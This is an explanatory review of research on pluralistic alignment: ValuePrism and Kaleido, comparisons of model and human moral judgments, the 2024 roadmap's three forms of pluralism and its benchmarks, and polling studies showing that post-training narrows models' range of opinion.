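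The second study also looked for groups whose values GPT-4 had neglected. Annotators agreed with 81% of the items on average, and no demographic group differed significantly from the rest after a correction for the number of tests. But the sample was too small to detect much, and it included only three Hindus, two Muslims and nobody from outside the United States. The 35 bisexual annotators reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for the 390 straight ones, a difference large enough to be worth testing on more people. Averages over all the items can also hide sharp disagreement about a single item. For the situation of sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life applied.

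In another check, Sorensen and colleagues picked out 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found counterparts for 97.5% of them in ValuePrism. The declaration is among the best-known documents of its kind, so a language model is likely to reproduce it. A better test would use considerations that often come up in everyday life but are rarely written about.

The researchers also worried about the opposite fault, false balance, where a model invents a respectable reason for something no reasonable person would defend. To test for it, they wrote descriptions of ten plainly bad acts, including genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido generated no considerations in favour of the bad acts and none against the good ones. They acknowledge that twenty extreme cases are limited evidence. Kaleido also makes odder mistakes, and in one example in the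 paper it counts compassion in favour of high-fiving someone because their dog has died.

The checks are good evidence that most of what is in ValuePrism is acceptable, but much weaker evidence that little is missing. Finding omissions would require starting with reasons that people gave without first seeing a model's list.

### Models and people on the same dilemmas

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected posts from a Reddit forum that passes verdicts on personal conflicts, along with the replies, which usually give reasons for the verdict. Because models may have memorised the forum or may side with the narrator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each.

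They then gave each dilemma to a model once for each human judgment and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 55% of people found an act acceptable and the model's verdict was "acceptable" 89% of the time, the gap was 0.34. Across all dilemmas, the average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Pooling the answers of ten models reduced it to 0.22. Giving the models an age and gender to impersonate did not narrow the gap for the best of them.

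The gap was small when people agreed and grew as they divided, to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the pool on the most contested dilemmas. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 0.05 where 95% of people agree and by 0.45 where 55% do. But it also reflects how the models behaved, since even the best often gave the same verdict nearly every time on contested dilemmas. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

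To compare people's justifications with models', Russo and colleagues ran Kaleido on both and grouped the 3,783 phrases it produced into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The difference was smaller within single dilemmas, where people scored 0.57 and models 0.46 on a measure of variety that runs from 0 to 1.

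This result bears on the objection to ValuePrism, but less directly than it may seem. Russo and colleagues asked models to judge and justify, whereas Sorensen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to list every consideration it could, and a model may be able to list many values that it seldom cites. The study also measured values with Kaleido, which learned its vocabulary from GPT-4. If people appealed to a value outside that vocabulary, Kaleido would have missed it or labeled it as a familiar one, and people's real range would be wider than the study found. Kaleido could also overstate people's range, since it may produce stray values more readily from a rambling Reddit comment than from a model's tidy paragraph.

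Russo and colleagues also tested whether giving models different values to reason from would change their verdicts. For each topic, such as family or work, they calculated how often people invoked each of the 60 values. They drew a few values at random in those proportions, told the model to judge the dilemma by them, and repeated the draw for each human judgment to be matched. The average gap between model and human judgments fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. The prompts did not reveal how people had voted. Profiles based on six broad moral categories from psychology did not narrow the gap, so the detail of the longer list seems to matter.

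The method needs data on the values of the people it is meant to match, in this case the users of one English-language forum. Its variety also appears only across many answers, while someone who asks for advice normally reads one. Russo and colleagues therefore had a model merge several value profiles into a single reply and showed the results to 100 people. The participants rated the merged replies as clearly more pluralistic than ordinary ones, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

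## The 2024 roadmap: three kinds of model and three kinds of benchmark

Kaleido can list the considerations on each side of a question, but it does not determine what a chatbot should do with them. The chatbot could present every view, argue from the user's own view, or answer the way people would vote. Sorensen and colleagues formally defined each option in their roadmap, which they released in February 2024 and presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna.

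Ten of the roadmap's twelve authors were at the University of Washington, one was at Stanford and one was at the Allen Institute for AI. Five had worked on Value Kaleidoscope, and Mitchell Gordon had led the work on juries of annotators. The American military provided part of the funding through the research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. The rest came from the Allen Institute and the Institute for Humane Studies, a non-profit that supports classical liberal scholarship.

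Sorensen and colleagues offer five arguments for pluralism in AI systems:

1. People want to customise their systems, so developers need to know which values users may choose and how well a model follows the choice.
2. Differences between people are information, and a model that keeps them may also make it easier to trace a decision to its source.
3. Developers now build one general system for all kinds of users and tasks, and a test with a single score hides where it does badly.
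4. Many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake.
5. AI should reflect and support human diversity. Exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

These arguments support different kinds of model, so a single definition of pluralism would have had trouble covering both. A customisable model changes its answers on request, and could show each user only the view that user already holds. Better deliberation requires nearly the opposite, a model that shows people views they did not ask for.

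### Correct answers, reasonable answers and the window

The definitions concern a model, M, that receives a query, x, and gives a response, y. Sorensen and colleagues begin by sorting the possible answers. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for safety for example. The reasonable answers to x make up its window:

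W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

The term "Overton window" comes from political science, where it means the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. The roadmap extends it to any question without one established answer.

A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window, and a single response can qualify by combining those answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), so it fails if it omits a reasonable answer or adds an unreasonable one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, measures these two failures separately. Coverage is the share of the viewpoints people hold that a response represents, and validity is the share of the viewpoints in the response that people in fact support. Coverage alone is not enough, because a model could score well by listing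 as many views as possible, whether or not anyone holds them. If people hold three views and a chatbot lists all three plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 60%.

Because the definition of a reasonable answer joins its two tests with "or", an answer can qualify through popular support alone. The tests will seldom conflict on a moral question, because there may be no evidence that could settle it, but they can conflict on a factual one. A conspiracy theory that a quarter of the population believes would count as reasonable even if it had no good evidence behind it and another answer were correct. A developer would need a separate rule to exclude it.

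Such a rule needs an agreed list of facts. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a study that asked diverse groups how chatbots should talk about sensitive topics. Many of the groups agreed that factuality should come first, but they would presumably have disagreed about what the facts are, such as who won the 2020 American presidential election.

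To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a population an open question and grouping similar replies. A second poll would ask which of these answers are reasonable, and the researchers would drop any that fell below a minimum level of support. Alternatively, researchers could list unreasonable answers and check a response against the list, using a program that judges whether one text implies another. Sorensen and colleagues consider advice the most obvious use, since chatbots at the time often gave confident but inconsistent advice, which studies had shown to influence users' judgment.

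Later researchers sometimes use a looser test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models clinical cases that set values against each other, and counted an explanation as Overton-pluralistic if it discussed values on both sides before making a recommendation. Average coverage was high, at 0.86. But the models still recommended a single course of action, whereas W(x) is a set of answers.

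### Steering a model and matching a population

Steerable pluralism starts from a set A of attributes that a model should be able to reflect. An attribute a can be a culture, a political or philosophical school, a single value or a combination of these. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every query x and every attribute a in A, its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model trained so closely to one outlook that nobody can steer it to another is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. They propose scoring faithfulness with human judges or a reward model for the attribute.

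"Faithfully" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. A model told to answer as a Catholic may well change its answer, but the change could be towards a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani therefore test whether the instruction brings the model's answers closer to those of actual Catholics. They also recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, to detect whether a model exaggerates differences between them.

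Even then, checking answers may not be enough, because a model can give the expected answer without applying the policy it is supposed to reflect. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models on decisions that organisations make under their own policies. In one domain, models were similarly accurate on the decisions but scored very differently on how well they followed the organisation's way of reaching them.

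Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, G. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of G is:

P(M answers y to x) = P(a member of G answers y to x)

This is useful to researchers who want to simulate a population or test a questionnaire before paying for real respondents, but it does not suit a customer service system, whose owner wants the same answer every time.

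The choice of G matters even when a model matches G perfectly. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages matches the overall population exactly, at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

### One question under three definitions

Suppose pollsters ask people whether schools should ban smartphones. Sixty per cent want a ban for the whole school day (answer A), 30% want one during lessons only (answer B), and 10% want no ban (answer C). A parent then asks a chatbot the same question.

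| Form of pluralism | What the chatbot should do | What the poll figures are for |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Set out A, B and C in its reply | Deciding whether 10% is enough for C to count as reasonable |
| Steerable, when told to reason as someone who would leave such matters to families | Give answer C | Nothing |
| Distributional | Give A in about 60 of 100 separate conversations, B in 30 and C in 10 | They are the target |

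No single output meets all three standards. A reply that sets out every position does not follow an instruction to reason from one of them. A reply that gives only C leaves out two reasonable answers. A single reply cannot be distributionally pluralistic, because the definition concerns how often a model gives each answer over many conversations.

Overton and distributional pluralism conflict across many conversations too. The roadmap measures mismatch by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A chatbot that always answers A is 0.49 away from the poll, while one that always lays out all three positions is 1 away, because no respondent gave that answer. Repeating the majority view therefore scores better than presenting every view. That ranking reverses if the researcher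 counts the three-part reply as one third A, one third B and one third C, which reduces its distance to 0.28.

One model could still serve all three purposes at different times. It could list the options for the parent, argue from a stated outlook for a student preparing a debate, and reproduce the poll results for a social scientist. Sorensen and colleagues expect each form to suit different uses and doubt that a single model can always satisfy all the conditions. The forms also overlap. If a steering instruction names a population, such as Japanese adults, its members will disagree, so a faithful reply must either present the range of their views or reflect how common each view is among them.

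### Benchmarks that keep the scores apart

Developers improve what they measure, so the other half of the roadmap covers benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Sorensen and colleagues call most of them monistic because they measure a single objective. A pluralistic benchmark has at least two objectives and measures each separately.

The simplest type is the multi-objective benchmark. Suppose three models have these invented scores:

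| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Q is a Pareto improvement on R, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither P nor Q is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both belong at the top of the ranking. Anyone who wants a single winner has to choose a commensurating function, the roadmap's term for a formula that combines the scores into one. Q wins if the scores are weighted equally, but P wins if helpfulness is weighted heavily.

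A multi-objective benchmark can use such formulas if it also reports every separate score, so that other people can apply their own weights. Developers already trade helpfulness against harmlessness, but often through their mix of training data or annotators' vague preferences, so nobody can see how much of one they give up for the other. The drawback of adding objectives is that comparing models takes more work and fewer models are beaten on every objective by another, since with twenty objectives almost any model is best at something.

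P and Q each have fixed behaviour. A trade-off steerable benchmark instead tests whether one model can move between such positions on request. It uses a set F of commensurating functions, steers the model to each function f in turn, and adds up the results:

total = sum of f(M_f) over every f in F

where M_f is the model after steering towards f. Suppose F has two members, one that puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness and one that puts 80% on harmlessness. A model that can behave like P for the first and like Q for the second scores 0.82 + 0.84 = 1.66. P itself, which ignores the instruction, scores 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.40, and Q scores 0.66 + 0.84 = 1.50.

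The formula rewards steerability here, but it also rewards scoring well on every objective. A model that always scored 0.85 on both objectives would total 1.70 and beat the steerable one. Sorensen and colleagues intend the sum to reward both qualities, but the total alone could not show which one a model had. Their formal condition for steerability requires a model steered towards f to score at least as well on f as the same model steered towards anything else. A model that ignores steering also meets this condition, because its score on f stays the same.

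### Three jurors and two answers

Jury-pluralistic benchmarks, which build on the juries of annotators in Jury Learning, use a jury of people in place of the objectives. Each juror has a function, j, that maps a query and a response to a number expressing how good the response is for that juror. A welfare function, w, combines the jurors' numbers into one, and a higher result means a better score for the model. The jury can mirror a country's population or, like the moderators' juries, give some groups extra seats.

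For w, Sorensen and colleagues give a family of functions from welfare economics. With n jurors,

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α ≥ 0 sets how heavily the function penalizes inequality between jurors. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean, the utilitarian choice. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of the n jurors' numbers. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest number on the jury. Economists call this the Rawlsian choice, after John Rawls's argument for judging arrangements by how the worst-off person fares.

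Suppose three jurors' satisfaction is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with answer A, and 0.6 each with answer B. B scores 0.60 by every method because its jurors are equally satisfied. A's mean is 1.9/3, or 0.63, so A wins by that method. A's geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.43, so B wins by that one.

| α | Meaning | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
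| 0.5 | | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | | 0.25 | 0.60 | B |
| Infinite | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

The winner changes at an α of about 0.21, so even a slight aversion to inequality is enough to protect the third juror.

The welfare function made less difference in an experiment with real people. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the DeepMind system from which the roadmap took this family of functions. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, and a welfare function picked the winner. Participants preferred the winning statements to the best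 human-written opinion in more than 65% of comparisons.

Bakker and colleagues then chose statements by the mean, product and minimum of the scores, and asked participants to rate the results. None of the methods did best by its own standard. The only clear difference between any two methods was that statements chosen by the mean did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect that choosing by the mean already raises the lowest scores. When every draft is written to please the whole group, there may be none like answer A, which delights two people and fails the third. The value of α matters only if the candidates differ enough in whom they please.

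Who sits on the jury can matter more than the voting rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a simulation in which artificial jurors had moral outlooks meant to represent different centuries. On a question about gender equality, sixteenth-century juries chose the same response in all 200 random draws under each of four voting rules. Twentieth-century juries most often chose a different response, in 67% to 97% of draws depending on the rule. When juries mixed jurors from three periods, all four rules gave the same result on only one of three questions. The choice of rule therefore mattered most for mixed juries, the kind a pluralist would want. Because the jurors were artificial, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real disagreement.

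Jury-pluralistic benchmarks take many people into account but can still reward a single compromise. Answer B may win with nothing in it that the first two jurors cared about, and a reader would not learn that those jurors disagreed with the third. Wu and Bodhwani caution against assuming that systems built for consensus or welfare will preserve disagreement.

### Objections and replies

Sorensen and colleagues list limitations for every definition. For Overton pluralism they name false balance, which is presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them, and they cite a study of how prestigious American newspapers covered global warming. They propose stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they concede that language models of the time were bad at this. They add that a pluralistic reply may be fairer than the alternative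 even if it is never fully neutral.

In the smartphone example, a chatbot could say that most people want a full ban and one in ten want none. This works because the disagreement is about policy. On a factual question, a claim's popularity can differ from its certainty, and a chatbot that accurately reports that 30% of people believe a falsehood may make the falsehood look respectable. For this reason, *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, treats false balance as a problem with facts. It also cites evidence that a false claim can sway readers even when the article corrects it. Labels would then help less than keeping the claim out of the window, but the definition's popularity test lets it in.

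Overton pluralism also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. In the smartphone poll, a threshold of 5% support includes all three answers, 15% excludes the people who want no ban, and 40% leaves only the majority view. At that highest threshold, Overton pluralism is hard to tell from ordinary alignment. Sorensen and colleagues grant that the window is hard to define and that panels of experts may not scale. They reply that this difficulty comes with being precise, that researchers should justify each design decision openly, and that their paper does not set out to say exactly whom or what to align models to. Whoever builds the benchmark therefore still has to do the hardest part of the work.

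Later work has met the same problem in its scoring criteria. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes to score whether a model revises its answers for principled reasons, which requires deciding whose idea of "principled" to use. A conservative rule would accept only revisions that cite peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one would also accept those based on lived experience, indigenous knowledge or moral intuition, so the same conversation would get different scores. Among other things, the paper suggests reporting the scores under several such rules and treating the spread as information.

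Sorensen and colleagues warn that steerable pluralism can lead to stereotyping, because a broad attribute such as "Muslim" or "conservative" can hide differences among the people it describes. They suggest that some evaluations should consider attributes in combination. That can help, but a survey of a thousand people may include only a handful of conservative Muslim women under thirty, and the estimate for them will be mostly noise. Developers also have to decide which attributes to allow, since some users will ask a model to reflect hatred. Sorensen and colleagues say models should follow many attributes "within an acceptable range", but they leave others to decide what is acceptable, as they do in defining the Overton window.

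Distributional pluralism has a different weakness, which is that it reproduces common opinions most often, including harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. If a developer judges answer A, with 60% support, to be harmful and removes it, the remaining answers, at 30% and 10%, become 75% and 25% of the model's output. The model is safer but no longer matches the population. The developer also has to exclude answer A by a separate judgment of harm, because an answer with majority support passes the window's own test of popularity.

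*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that unequal social conditions shape the opinions that polls record, so a model that reproduces poll results may perpetuate existing bias and exclusion while appearing neutral. It also asks whether the target population should be all users, a local community, experts or historically marginalised groups. The roadmap likewise notes that ChatGPT has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended questions there is no data on how common each answer is.

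The roadmap does not resolve the objection that some values cannot be traded off against each other. A trade-off steerable benchmark needs an exchange rate between values such as honesty and kindness, and many value pluralists deny that any such rate exists. Sorensen and colleagues accept that these benchmarks, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with that view.

Jury-pluralistic benchmarks also need a common scale, in this case across people. Bakker and colleagues state that, for simplicity, they assume a given number means the same strength of preference for everyone. In the three-juror example, the mean favours A because two gains of 0.3 outweigh one loss of 0.5. But if the third juror rates cautiously, so that their drop of 0.5 represents a loss others would rate as 0.7, then B should win, and there is no way to tell this from the ratings. With an ordinary mean, a juror who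 gives extreme ratings can also outweigh many who give moderate ones.

A multi-objective benchmark avoids the objection as long as nobody merges the scores, but then a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release P or Q. The objection applies less to the definitions of pluralistic models than to the benchmarks, since a chatbot can explain how a policy would reduce liberty and increase equality without putting the two on one scale. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats the incommensurability of values as the reason for pluralistic alignment and still adopts all three forms from the roadmap.

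### What was new and what remained open

Sorensen and colleagues claim three advances over earlier work. First, they brought scattered approaches under common definitions. Second, they proposed kinds of pluralism that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored, such as Overton pluralism. Third, they argued that developers should in many cases try to raise models' scores on comparisons with opinion polls, which earlier researchers had used mainly to find out whose views the models reflected.

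The claims are fair, although the juries and welfare functions came from earlier papers and researchers were already comparing answer distributions. The roadmap's main contribution was to separate goals that researchers had been calling by one name, so they could say that a model had succeeded at one and failed at another. Researchers still used its three forms as the standard division in 2026, though they did not always agree on what belongs in each. Ziems and colleagues count personalisation, fitting a model to a single user, as a kind of steerable pluralism, but Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate subject, because predicting one person's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many.

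The roadmap left most of the technical work undone. It hypothesised that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, but offered only initial evidence, including a small experiment with base and post-trained models. Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to make a model's answers match a population's. They suggested training on more text from the population or on its survey answers, but did not know whether training on survey answers would generalise to new questions. They also knew of no standard trade-off steerable benchmark for language models. For juries, they left open how to choose the jurors and how to estimate each juror's preferences without collecting large amounts of data from them.

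They also did not know how pluralistic existing chatbots were in the Overton sense, or how to make them more so. One proposal was to draw many answers from a model, treat them as a rough window, and train the model to write a synthesis. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the roadmap with first formalising the concept, describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. But a window built from a model's own answers can contain only views that the model already produces, and GPT-4's lists limited ValuePrism in the same way.

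## Does alignment training narrow the range of opinion?

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. They based this on their own small experiment and on two 2023 studies that put opinion-poll questions to language models.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers don't have to ask it the same question repeatedly to see how its answers are distributed. They label the poll's options A, B, C and D, record the probability the model assigns to each letter, and rescale those probabilities to add up to 1. They can then compare the result with the percentages from the poll.

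### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, while a model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The simplest measure of the mismatch is total variation, which is half the sum of the gaps:

(|0.6 − 0.95| + |0.3 − 0.05| + |0.1 − 0|) / 2 = 0.35

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to agree.

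The Jensen-Shannon distance is computed from the average of the two distributions, which is (0.775, 0.175, 0.05). The KL divergence, which RLHF uses for its penalty, is 0.077 from the people's answers to this average and 0.131 from the model's. The mean of those two numbers, 0.104, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.32, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. These figures use natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the distance is 0.39, which is why Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both the quantity and the base.

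Neither measure reflects the order of the options. If A, B and C stand for "a great deal", "some" and "not at all", a move from C to A is a bigger change than a move from B to A. The Wasserstein distance includes the number of steps between options. Turning the people's answers into the model's means moving 0.25 of the answers by one step and 0.10 by two, which comes to 0.45. Dividing by the largest possible value, 2, gives 0.225.

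All three distances measure mismatch, but a model can be badly mismatched without being narrow. A narrow range of answers has low entropy. In the table below, both models have a total variation distance of 0.35 from the people's answers, but only the first has a narrow range.

| | A, B, C | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein, rescaled | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | | | | 0.90 |
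| Narrow model | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Shifted model | 0.25, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.175 | 0.86 |

### American polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It contains 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The paper scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs as 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, so a perfect match scores 1. The narrow model above would score 0.775.

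All 60 groups were closer in opinion to the general public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

The scores for particular groups show what changed with post-training. The table compares one base model and one post-trained model from each company.

| Group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) |
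|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

In this study, OpenAI's post-trained model matched every group in the table worse than the base model did, including liberals. The drop was largest for the very conservative and the poor. People often cite the study as evidence that human feedback made chatbots liberal, but that is true only in the relative sense that the post-trained model matched liberals better than it matched conservatives.

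The explanation is that text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions. To test whether the model had settled on some group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's real distribution of answers until the top answer dominated. The model's answers were close to the exaggerated distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, although real Democrats were divided about him.

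AI21's post-trained model hardly differed from its base model, so training on human feedback does not always have this effect. Santurkar and colleagues could not determine what made the difference because they had to rely on what the companies had published. They warn that some models they treated as base models, including j1-grande, may already have been instruction-tuned.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" also tested telling each model which group to answer for, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the named group's opinions. But most groups saw a similar improvement, so a model that had represented some groups poorly still did.

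### Polls from many countries

After moving to Anthropic, Durmus led a study with a wider range of respondents, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The study tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a short list of written principles. The researchers scored the similarity between the model's answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

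The model's answers to the pollsters' original questions were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its probabilities were also far more concentrated on a single answer than people's responses were. On a question about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

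Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. The overall scores improved, but some answers became caricatures. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time. When it was asked how a Russian would answer, this rose to 73.9%, compared with about 31% of real Russians. Its rate of choosing "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5%, compared with 42% of real Russians. The instruction had replaced one narrow distribution of answers with another. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

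The roadmap cites this study as support for its hypothesis, but the support is weak. The main results cover one post-trained model with no base model for comparison, so they show that its answers were concentrated but not that post-training caused this. Durmus and colleagues did vary the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a model can become narrower without changing which country it most resembles.

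### Before and after

A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues did this with models from Meta (LLaMA and LLaMA 2), Google (Gemma) and OpenAI (GPT-3). They used GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-item personality questionnaire, and averaged the results over five prompt wordings. Each cell gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and people's answers, before and after post-training.

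| Model | Japan | United States | Germany | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca version | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu version | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
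| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance between the models' answers and those of human respondents grew in 23 of the 24 comparisons after alignment training. Entropy also fell, so the models' range of answers had narrowed as well as shifted. Japanese and American respondents are 0.26 apart on the same scale, so even the base version of Gemma was further from each group than the two groups are from each other.

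The exception is GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where post-training brought the answers closer to people's. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about all the GPT-3 results because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models by the time of the experiment, and nobody outside the company could confirm that the two they tested were a base model and its post-trained descendant. The other models do not have this problem, but "post-training" covers several stages, and the comparison cannot show which of them moved the answers away from people's.

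The roadmap also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. In pretraining, the model minimises its cross-entropy on the text it reads. If people give answer y with frequency p(y) and the model gives it probability q(y), the cross-entropy is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's distribution, q, equals the human distribution, p. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent over three answers, a model that matches them has a loss of 0.90, and one that answers (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) has a loss of 1.46. A model that gives no probability to an answer people use has an infinite loss. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for giving a minority's answer too little probability. Sorensen and colleagues argue that post-training objectives lack this property. In the earlier example of a 60–40 vote, RLHF could push the probability of the losing answer almost to zero.

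The argument has limits, some of which Sorensen and colleagues state. A model that sees the same text repeatedly may memorise it, and clues in the wording can reveal which answer a writer is about to give. Pretraining also teaches a model how opinion divides among people who write on the internet. Pollsters don't sample that population, and its opinions may divide quite differently from those of Japanese or German adults. Finally, post-training doesn't necessarily make the match to a population worse just because it doesn't reward matching one, so only the measurements show that it usually did.

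### Several views in one answer

All these tests make the model choose one letter. In a longer answer, a chatbot can give two opinions, and Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the missing diversity appears within such answers.

One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, sampling five answers to each question from each model. It measured how similar two answers were by the proportion of words they shared. On the controversial questions, the average overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, so by this measure post-training reduced diversity. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

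Longer answers might share more words because they use more of the common ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5's answers were less than a quarter as long as the chat model's but even more alike, at 0.45.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had lost information found in the base model's answers. They used GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base model answer was and how fully an answer from the chat model covered its content. When the chat model left something out, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful, such as a fragment of computer code. They also used GPT-4 to sort the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides, consistently across samples.

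Suppose the base model answers a question yes three times out of five and no twice, while the chat model sets out both sides all five times. The chat model gives only one kind of answer, so it would count as collapsed on a distributional test. But someone who asks once, as most people do, sees two positions from the chat model and only one from the base model. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism.

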